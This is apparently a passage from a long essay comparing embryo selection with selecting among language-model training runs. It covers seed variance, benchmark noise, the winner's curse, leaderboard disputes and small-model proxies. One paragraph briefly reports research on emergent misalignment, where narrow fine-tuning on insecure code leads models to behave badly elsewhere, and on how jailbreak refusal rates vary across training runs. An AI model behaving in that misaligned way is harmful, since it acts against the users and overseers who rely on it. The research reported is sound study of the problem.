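Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, come closest to Jordan's subtraction for language models. They did 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They tested each run on 120 problems per skill, mostly in mathematics, and sampled four answers to every problem. Because the answers are sampled at random, a model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.42 points. Chance in the answers accounted for 86 percent of the variance between seeds, leaving a standard deviation of 0.53 points for differences between the trained models.

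Even 0.53 points may overstate the true spread, because every run was tested on the same 120 problems. If each run's chance of solving a given problem varied independently, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, that variation alone would produce a spread of 0.53 points on this test, and it would not carry over to new problems.

These results suggest that Jordan's finding often holds for language models when training goes smoothly. The evidence is thinner for large models, since none of these studies repeatedly pretrained a model with more than seven billion parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) offers a hint about the effect of size by comparing the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to the next word. The models grew less alike early in training and then slowly became more alike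 again, and larger models did so faster. But predictions of rare words continued to vary, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

### Failed runs and unstable behaviour

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model of about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran the same recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the error from the choice of test questions at ±3.4 points and describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large. That variation was larger than every effect they had attributed to better data or a better recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions.

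Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The 95 percent interval around the 4.4-point estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and the estimate depends on a single bad run. That run omitted the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, and it did much worse on logic. A fault of that size would show up on new questions too. Choosing the best of the three runs gains 2.6 points over their average but only 0.2 over the other good run. In a case like this, the developer mainly needs to notice the failure and discard the bad run.

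Developers may be able to spot an unusual run from its training records, without a benchmark. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and they were the only two with sudden spikes in training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

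Otherwise, the runs at each size had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bias scores varied more from seed to seed, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to unreliable tests. Unreliable tests may also explain the differences in bias between seeds that Yahia and colleagues measured.

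Chance in training may nevertheless affect some behaviours more than it affects average accuracy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to behave badly in unrelated areas. Only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. Stopping the fine-tuning early eliminated the problem and preserved 93 percent of performance on the narrow task, so developers could fix it without finding a good seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 safety-trained models. They attributed 49 percent of the variance in refusal rates to the data recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the seed used in later training, though the interval for the recipe's share extends from 12 to 70 percent.

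### Widening the pool by design

Parents cannot change how much their embryos differ, because their own DNA determines it. But differences between siblings, such as in height, are large and lasting, whereas longer training nearly erased the true differences between Jordan's networks. Embryo selection therefore uses a weak score to choose among embryos that differ a lot, while selection between seeds often chooses among runs whose true performance barely differs.

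Developers can create more variation by changing the training recipe than by changing the seed. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two collections of web text. Runs trained on one collection averaged 15.4 points on Core, an average of benchmark scores, and runs trained on the other averaged 14.2, with standard deviations of just under 0.4 points. The worst seed on the better collection beat the best seed on the other. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 runs on the weaker collection would be expected to score slightly below an average run on the better one, even if all the measured spread reflected real differences between runs.

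Not all changes to the recipe produce lasting differences. Chen and colleagues measured how reliably the effects of several choices persisted when they retrained with new seeds. Reliability was 0.80 for adding data for a second skill, 0.52 for the order in which the model learned two skills, and only 0.20 for mixing the skills versus teaching them one after the other, judged by performance on the skill taught last. The largest effect of order was 6.2 points, but two repetitions of the same comparison gave +1.0 and −1.5. A developer who fills a pool with different orderings may therefore add very little true spread. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 training datasets with three seeds each. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points on most tests, so a comparison could reliably separate two datasets only if they differed by more than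 that noise.

When a change does add true spread, selection benefits twice. A larger σ raises the gain directly and also improves the correlation between measured and true scores, because the amount of luck stays about the same. Take the earlier invented example of eight runs with a true standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.5, where the gain was 0.36 points. Suppose luck alone keeps the correlation below 1. The variance from luck is then 0.75, three times the true variance of 0.25. If the developer varies the recipe until the true standard deviation is 1.5 points, the true variance becomes 2.25, the reliability 0.75 and the correlation 0.866. The gain is now

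1.424 × 0.866 × 1.5 points ≈ 1.85 points

In this example, tripling the spread multiplied the gain by five. But a more varied pool can have a lower average, and here it is better only if its average is lower by less than about 1.5 points.

A recipe with a wide spread can easily fail that test. *PRIOR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, starting from two different versions and using three seeds for each. From one starting version, the runs averaged 69.58 percent with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. From the other, they averaged 67.47 percent with a standard deviation of 1.08. The second starting version offers far more to select from, but the expected result for its best run out of ten is

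67.47 + 1.539 × 1.08 ≈ 69.1 percent

That is still below an average run from the first version, even if the whole spread is real and the developer identifies the best run without error. Standard deviations from three seeds are imprecise, but a developer in this position would do better by changing the starting version than by training more seeds.

Developers can also benefit from the differences between runs without selecting among them. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so errors made by only a few tend to cancel out. Jordan trained image networks without the usual random alterations to the training pictures. The networks averaged 87.5 percent accuracy individually, but a large ensemble of them reached 91.2 percent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying the seed also improves ensembles of language models, and that varying either the initial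 parameters or the order of the data provides most of the benefit. But the developer has to run every member of the ensemble each time someone uses it, which takes far more computation than running one selected model.

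## Measurement noise and the inflated score of the winner

Noise in a benchmark lowers the gain from selection because it weakens the correlation between proxy and target. It also inflates the top candidate's score, so a developer who doesn't correct for this will overestimate the chosen model.

### How noise weakens a correlation

To see why noise shrinks the correlation by the square root of the reliability, treat each measured score as a true score plus luck. The luck has nothing to do with the target, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which measures how far score and target vary together. But it widens the spread of the scores. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the wider spread lowers it:

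observed correlation = validity × (SD of true scores / SD of measured scores) = validity × √reliability

The selection gain from the earlier formula then becomes

gain = e(n) × validity × √reliability × σ

Suppose a developer has eight runs whose true performance has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and can test them on either a short set of real tasks from users or a long mathematics exam. Making a test k times as long divides the variance from luck by k, which changes a reliability of R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). With invented values for both tests, quadrupling the length has these effects:

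| | Short test of real tasks | Long mathematics exam |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reliability | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gain from the best of eight (points) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Reliability at four times the length | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Correlation at four times the length | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gain at four times the length (points) | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The two tests start out equally useful, but only the short one is worth lengthening. A developer can estimate reliability by testing the same runs on two sets of questions, as Jordan did with two halves of a test set. Estimating validity is harder because it requires some measurement of the target itself.

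Noise in measuring the target matters less because it doesn't affect how candidates are ranked. Herasight could therefore fairly correct its accuracy figure for noise in the reasoning test. A developer forecasting a gain should not make the same correction for noise in the benchmark, because the choice still depends on the noisy scores.

### Signal and noise in 30 benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks are reliable enough to guide development. They evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks and defined two quantities, each divided by the average score so that benchmarks with different scales are comparable:

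- Signal is the largest difference between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints.

They measured noise by how much a benchmark's score varied between checkpoints, because a developer already has the checkpoints. To check this measure, they trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order.

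Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, meaning the share of dataset pairs that small models rank in the same order as large models do. The signal-to-noise ratio was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks and model sizes. Steady scores don't make a benchmark useful if all the models score about the same, and a noisy benchmark can still help if the models' scores differ a lot.

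If the scores of 25 equally good models differed only by luck, the best and worst would still be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average (twice e(25)). A ratio below about 4 is therefore no evidence that the models really differ. The ratio is not a reliability, and a value above 1 does not mean that signal outweighs noise.

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to improve benchmarks. The simplest was to average each model's scores over its last few checkpoints. When they did this for both the 60-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter models, decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent, but decision accuracy changed by less than a point on most individual benchmarks. Averaging also helped when they compared unfinished runs to predict which would end up ahead.

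Another remedy was to drop noisy subtasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios made decisions 2.6 points more accurate. On AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, six subtasks did 5 points better than the full set. Some of this improvement may be luck if the same models were used to pick the subtasks and to test them. Dropping 41 MMLU subjects also narrows what the exam covers, which could lower its validity.

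Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of badly made questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of their questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But chance would put about 7 there, so the evidence is weak.

The most effective remedy was to change how the benchmark scores answers. Benchmarks usually count an answer as right or wrong, so a small model that fails nearly every problem gets almost the same score regardless of its training data. Heineman and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte of text. This measure shows progress long before the model can solve a problem.

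| | Ratio, right or wrong | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, right or wrong (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

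In this comparison, models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with one billion. When answers were marked right or wrong, GSM8K scores predicted the ranking slightly worse than chance. Decision accuracy improved for 90 percent of the benchmarks.

These results show higher reliability but provide less evidence of validity. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so 76.7 percent is the success rate for predicting which large model gives the correct answers more probability. A developer who wants a model that solves problems still has to check whether that large model also solves more of them.

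### The winner's curse

The top scorer in a pool is usually both good and lucky, and the reliability shows how much of its lead is luck. Take ten runs from the earlier example in which true scores accounted for 16 of the 25 units of variance, a reliability of 0.64. The top scorer will on average be 1.539 × 5 = 7.7 points above the pool's average. To predict its true score, multiply that lead by the covariance of true and measured scores (16) divided by the variance of measured scores (25), which is the reliability:

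expected true score = pool average + reliability × (measured score − pool average)

The expected true lead is 0.64 × 7.7 = 4.9 points. The other 2.8 points are luck and will disappear on new questions. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average. If s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, the winner's score is too high by

inflation = e(n) × (1 − reliability) × s

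on average, so a larger pool makes the inflation worse as well as raising the gain.

When reliability is low, almost all of a measured lead is noise, on average. Jordan's fully trained image networks averaged 94.42 percent, with a reliability of about 0.05. A network that scored 95 percent was 0.58 percentage points above the average, but its expected true lead was only 0.03 points.

When every candidate has taken the same test, shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the order, but it can change the order when some candidates have been tested more than others. Suppose the pool's average is 60 percent and the true standard deviation is 5 points. Model A scores 72 percent on 36 questions and model B scores 70 percent on 500. The reliability is about 0.27 for the short test and 0.84 for the long one. The expected true scores are therefore 63.3 percent for A and 68.4 percent for B, so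 the developer should choose B.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 14 of them, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults. In February 2026 it had 500 tasks and 173 entries, with two entries tied for the lead at 79.2 percent. To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues simulated new tests. They drew 268 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on them, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because chance affects scores more on 268 tasks than on 500.

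The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which puts the leaders' expected true score at 78.3 percent. The correction is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard record in 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. In the simulated tests, the two leaders each came first about 30 percent of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26 percent of the time.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked a winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. For the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 on one with 50. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The method estimates only the inflation that comes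 from which tasks happen to be on the test, so it misses any that comes from entrants tuning their systems on the public tasks.

A developer can avoid the winner's curse by choosing the model with one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Retesting only the winner corrects the reported score but cannot show whether another run was better. In the example with ten runs, retesting all of them and averaging each run's two scores would raise the expected true lead of the chosen run from 4.9 to 5.4 points, out of a possible 6.2. The extra tests cost money, particularly when a paid AI judge or a person has to score each answer, as Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring What Matters*.

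### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site computes scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two language models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, it traced ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The paper argues that publishing only the highest of many noisy scores inflates the published score and puts companies that submit a single model at a disadvantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

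To measure the effect of luck alone, researchers submitted the same eight-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Measurement noise alone could explain the gap between the identical copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. Publishing the better score would add about 6 points on average. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places, but one pair of scores is not enough to estimate how much companies gained in practice.

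Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of variants, but they give conflicting estimates of the gain, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

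A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, luck gives the win rate a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 points on the Elo scale. The luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points (2.249 × 6.3).

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality between a company's variants. Finding the best variant is a proper use of a benchmark, so only the lucky part of the winner's score is an error. If the true scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 10 points and luck added noise with a standard deviation of 6, the top variant would score about 23 points above their average, of which 17 would be real and 6 luck.

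Users who share the voters' tastes benefit from the 17 points. But a rival whose models are equally good on average, and who submits only one, would still be expected to score 23 points lower. Removing the luck would not remove that advantage, so who may test privately is a separate question from the statistical one. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test many variants as far as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

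Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private variants to about three at a time. LMArena chose instead to keep private testing and collect new votes. Under the site's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants, and the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release.

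New votes work as a retest, but they remove all of the inflation only if the site drops the old votes from the score. If a model was chosen on 3,000 votes and 2,000 new ones are added, three-fifths of the inflation remains.

### Why testing an embryo again changes little

Studies of repeated DNA readings confirm that a second biopsy would change an embryo's score very little. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores*, used DNA from six adults that two Australian research groups had each read dozens of times over many years. For 115 traits, repeated readings with the same technology and software gave nearly the same polygenic scores. Once the weights are fixed, a score can change only if the laboratory misreads a variant or fails to read it.

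Errors in reading embryo DNA are small, even though the samples contain only a few cells. *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos* (Kumar, Im and colleagues, 2022) compared embryo readings with DNA from the ten children born from those embryos. For samples taken on the fifth day, 99.0 to 99.4 percent of the readings at positions used in the scores were correct. The R² between the embryos' scores and the children's was 0.947. The ten children came from ten different couples, and siblings' scores vary half as much as those of unrelated people. The same errors would therefore matter about twice as much when ranking one couple's embryos. Most of the researchers worked for companies that sell genetic tests.

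Embryo scores can be noisier when they come from cheaper data. *ImputePGTA*, a preprint from Herasight, describes software that reconstructs an embryo's genome from its parents' DNA and the data that clinics already collect to count chromosomes. When the clinic had used a genotyping array, a chip that reads several hundred thousand positions, embryo scores differed from scores taken after birth by only 0.023 standard deviations on average. With the sparse sequencing that most clinics use, the difference was 0.16, and noise reduced the expected gain from selection by about 5 to 10 percent, which is the most that better data could recover. Since the gain is proportional to the square root of reliability, a loss of that size implies a reliability of about 0.8 to 0.9.

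A retest doesn't correct errors in the weights or account for causes that the score leaves out. Lin and colleagues point out that improved weights will change how people rank, so the same DNA reading could give parents a different top embryo a few years later.

The winner's curse affects embryo selection mostly before any embryo is scored, when association studies estimate the effects of a huge number of variants. The largest estimates usually owe some of their size to chance, so many methods for building scores shrink the weights. The method that Lin and colleagues used assumes a likely distribution of effect sizes and gives each variant its average effect given that distribution and the data. If the resulting score is well calibrated among siblings, a predicted advantage of 2.4 cm for the top embryo needs no further correction. Benchmark scores are not shrunk in this way, so the developer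 has to shrink them or test the model on fresh questions.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Parents have to choose a particular embryo, but a developer can combine several checkpoints into one model. This method, called weight averaging, sets each of the new model's parameters, or weights, to its average value across the checkpoints. Unlike an ensemble, the new model takes no more computation to run than any one checkpoint.

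Weight averaging can produce a model better than any checkpoint that went into it. We can picture the training error as a bowl, with the best parameter values at the bottom. Each training step uses only a small sample of the data, so late in training the parameters keep moving around the bottom without settling there. Checkpoints miss the bottom in different directions, and averaging them partly cancels the misses.

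An idealised calculation shows why averaging checkpoints can work better than selecting one. Suppose the bowl has 1,000 equally important directions, and ten checkpoints miss the bottom independently in each. The error rises with the square of the distance from the bottom, so averaging all ten removes 90 percent of the excess error. Picking the best of the ten, even with a perfect test, removes only 7 percent, because large misses in some directions offset small ones in others and leave all ten about equally far from the bottom.

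Real checkpoints share most of their training history, so they tend to miss in similar directions, and averaging cannot remove the shared part of their misses. If their misses had a correlation of 0.9, averaging would remove 9 percent of the excess error and perfect selection would remove 3 percent. Real bowls are also less regular than this one, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions of the improvement in any particular model.

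Averaging also doesn't require the developer to know which checkpoint is best. That is useful in cases like the one Chang and colleagues studied, where validation scores were almost no help in choosing. The Olmo 3 team used this method when it merged checkpoints.

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints works only if the checkpoints lie in the same low-loss region. Two models trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their parameters arranged differently, and their average may not work at all. The developer therefore needs to test the merged model separately. If the developer tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is again subject to the winner's curse.

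## Predicting a large model from small or early ones

Retesting a small model makes its score more reliable, but doesn't show how well a large model trained on the same data will do. Several groups have tested this by training the large models too and counting how often the small models' scores correctly predicted which large model would do better. Some of these proxies predict much better than current polygenic scores, while others do no better than chance.

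### Ranking datasets with small models

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from four million to about one billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three seeds for each combination of size and dataset, for a total of 1,050 models, and stopped some of them early. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of science, general knowledge and common sense. In each of the 300 pairs of datasets, the winner was the dataset whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score over the three seeds.

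Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner in about 80 percent of pairs, and training one takes about 2 percent of the computation needed for a billion-parameter model. This decision accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the computation used for the small models. Heineman and colleagues found 68.9 percent accuracy for 60-million-parameter models on a different set of benchmarks, which fits this pattern.

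The 300 pairs all come from the same 25 datasets, so the 80 percent is less certain than it would be with 300 independent pairs. If the datasets were a random sample of those a developer might consider, the 95 percent interval would run from about 71 to 89 percent. Several are also mixtures or filtered versions of one another, so there is even less independent evidence.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results at several sizes and extending it to the large model. For the same amount of computation, none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size. In theory, a curve could identify a dataset that does worse than another at small sizes but better at large ones, which a ranking at one size can't do. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that accuracy rises with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on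 still others, so no one kind of curve fits them all.

The ten benchmarks in the average differed greatly in how easy they were to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models that used about 100,000 times less computation than the large ones gave useful rankings. HellaSwag needed far more computation, and SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, only unfinished versions of the billion-parameter models themselves did better than chance.

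When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability each gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from about chance to 80 percent. They still judged the large models by the number of problems solved, which is something developers care about. On two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near chance unless the researchers judged the large models by probability too. Perhaps billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that ranking them by the number solved yields mostly noise.

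### From pairs to variance explained

We can compare these results with polygenic scores by converting decision accuracy into a correlation. The conversion is standard statistics, but using it to compare embryo selection with model selection is new.

Suppose proxy and target follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. For two candidates drawn at random, the difference in proxy and the difference in target also have correlation ρ. The proxy orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. Rescale each difference to a standard deviation of 1, and call the proxy difference u. The target difference is then ρu + √(1 − ρ²)v, where v is independent of u. Plotted on a plane, the possible values of u and v form a round cloud, so the probability of landing in a wedge is the wedge's share of the full circle. The signs agree in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ).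 Dividing their total by 2π gives

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and, turned round,

ρ = sin(π × (decision accuracy − 1/2))

A decision accuracy of 80 percent implies a correlation of sin(0.3π) = 0.81 and an R² of 0.65. The interval from 71 to 89 percent corresponds to an R² between about 0.38 and 0.89.

For embryos the calculation runs the other way, from R² to pairs. The 2019 scores that Karavani and colleagues used had an R² of 0.243 for height and 0.043 for IQ. Halving the score variance and the genetic variance for siblings, as before, and taking heritabilities of 0.8 for height and 0.6 for IQ, gives these correlations between siblings' scores and traits:

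height: √(0.243/2) / √(0.2 + 0.8/2) = 0.45

IQ: √(0.043/2) / √(0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.18

So the height score would put two siblings of the same sex in the right order about 65 percent of the time, and the IQ score about 56 percent. The calculation assumes that parents pair up at random, that siblings share no non-genetic influences, and that the score works as well within families as between them. It also assumes that the link between score and trait will hold as the child grows up, although *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* warns that a changing environment could alter it. Herasight's newer score for cognitive ability would order about 60 percent of sibling pairs correctly.

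The table puts these figures beside two of Jordan's results for repeated runs, converted in the same way.

| Pair to put in order | Decision accuracy (%) | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings, by 2019 IQ score | 56 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Seeds of an image network, by test score | 57 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Siblings, by 2019 height score | 65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Datasets, by 150-million-parameter models | 80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
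| Seeds of BERT large, by test score | 88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The correlation for the seeds is only with accuracy on new questions of the same kind, so it could be lower for performance in actual use. Even so, model proxies range from about as weak as the polygenic score for IQ to much stronger than the one for height.

Even if the 2019 scores were used to compare unrelated people instead of siblings, they would order only 66 percent of pairs correctly for height and 57 percent for IQ, so the dataset proxy would still be more accurate. Its advantage depends on how much the datasets differ. If a developer had already discarded the poor ones, and the true spread among the rest were a third of what it was while the small models' errors stayed as large, decision accuracy would fall from 80 to 64 percent, about what the height score achieves between siblings.

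### Combining eighty statistics

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, built a proxy for downstream performance that has the same form as a polygenic score. They gave each candidate model a problem and a solution written by a stronger model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each point in the solution, Patel and colleagues compared the candidate's probabilities with the actual next token.

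They computed ten statistics from the comparison. One records whether the actual token was among the model's five most likely choices, and another measures how widely the model spread its probabilities. They averaged each statistic over the solution in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight. That produced 80 numbers for each model and benchmark, which they combined into a single score:

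score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₀s₈₀

Using pairs of models whose ranking on other benchmarks was known, an algorithm fitted the weights to give the better model in each pair the higher score. The candidate model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Even if it would fail at the first step, it may assign high probability to the later steps once it has read the earlier ones.

Patel and colleagues used 18 models in their test, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six benchmarks in competition mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. They learned the weights from four benchmarks and a random 60 percent of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks, with 20 random selections of models. Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely the models' order by score matched their order by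 accuracy. The last two columns of the table are new conversions that assume normal distributions.

| Proxy | Mean rank correlation | Implied R² | Implied decision accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | 0.14 | 62 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 | 0.31 | 69 |
| Three statistics | 0.78 | 0.63 | 79 |
| All 80 statistics | 0.81 | 0.68 | 81 |

Loss on general web text thus predicts performance on hard reasoning tasks about as poorly as the better polygenic scores predict their traits. The combined score is about as accurate as the 150-million-parameter models were for datasets, and unlike loss on web text, it uses worked solutions to the target tasks.

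These results are imprecise because they come from only 18 models and six benchmarks. A rank correlation of 0.81 on one benchmark has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.93, and averaging over six benchmarks helps only a little because they all use the same models. The target benchmarks were new to the algorithm, but in each round it had set its weights using more than half of the models. The models also differ more than a hundredfold in size, which makes them easier to rank than the candidates one developer would usually compare. The main comparison doesn't show how well size alone would have ranked the models.

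The resemblance to a polygenic score is also only partial. Association studies estimate genetic effects from hundreds of thousands of people, whereas Patel and colleagues learned 80 weights from about 11 models at a time. Three statistics were enough for almost the full result, so the useful information is concentrated in far fewer variables than genetic effects are.

Patel and colleagues then used single statistics to compare the 25 datasets. Results from models with four million parameters, trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's computation, correctly predicted the better dataset in more than 85 percent of pairs. However, the researchers chose the best of the 80 statistics after seeing the results, which can inflate its apparent accuracy (the winner's curse). With 25 datasets, a decision accuracy of 85 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. If all 80 statistics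 were equally good and had independent errors, the best would appear about 9 points more accurate than it was. The statistics overlap heavily, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but measuring it would require a test on new datasets.

The same approach can predict results late in a training run from early checkpoints. For a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from loss and 5.5 when predicting from the amount of computation. This may be accurate enough to identify a run that will end with poor results, but it is too rough to choose between repeated runs whose true scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

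### When fine-tuning changes the order

In the studies of datasets, the target was the score of a large pretrained model, or base model. Most people use models that have also had post-training, which includes fine-tuning and other later training. The best base model may not be the best after post-training.

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model. The variants differed in their training data and in their training objective, the task a model practises during training. Some learned to predict the next token, while others learned to fill gaps in a text. The researchers fine-tuned every variant for commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

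The usual measure of a base model is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of the 1,225 pairs, depending on the task. That implies a correlation of about −0.4 to −0.5 between how well a variant predicts text and how well it does after fine-tuning. The mix of objectives probably contributed, since a model trained to predict the next token has an advantage on perplexity whether or not it learns well from fine-tuning.

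The most accurate single proxy was the base model's score on questions with retrieved documents and five worked examples in the prompt, which identified the better variant in 70 to 77 percent of pairs. The base model's score on a task was sometimes a poor predictor of its score on the same task after fine-tuning. For questions answered from memory, it was right in only 47 percent of pairs. A classifier trained to combine five proxies was right in 73 to 75 percent of pairs among variants it had not seen, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. It was barely better than chance for the fifth of pairs that were closest after fine-tuning, and about 90 percent accurate for the fifth that were furthest apart. The best variant was always among the classifier's top eight, so the method is more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing the single best variant.

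A base model can also improve while its fine-tuned version gets worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model kept improving until the end of its training on three trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the final checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse than a checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens on a test of its responses, and about 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. These figures average three fine-tuning runs, so a single unlucky seed does not explain them.

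Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and a change of a given size does more damage after longer pretraining. They tested this on models of 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise of a fixed size to them. The damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, until it outweighed the gains from further pretraining. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn.

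The seven-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline after training on three trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the small model's decline began after more than 2,000. Larger models may therefore decline in the same way if trained for longer, but the experiments don't establish whether they do.

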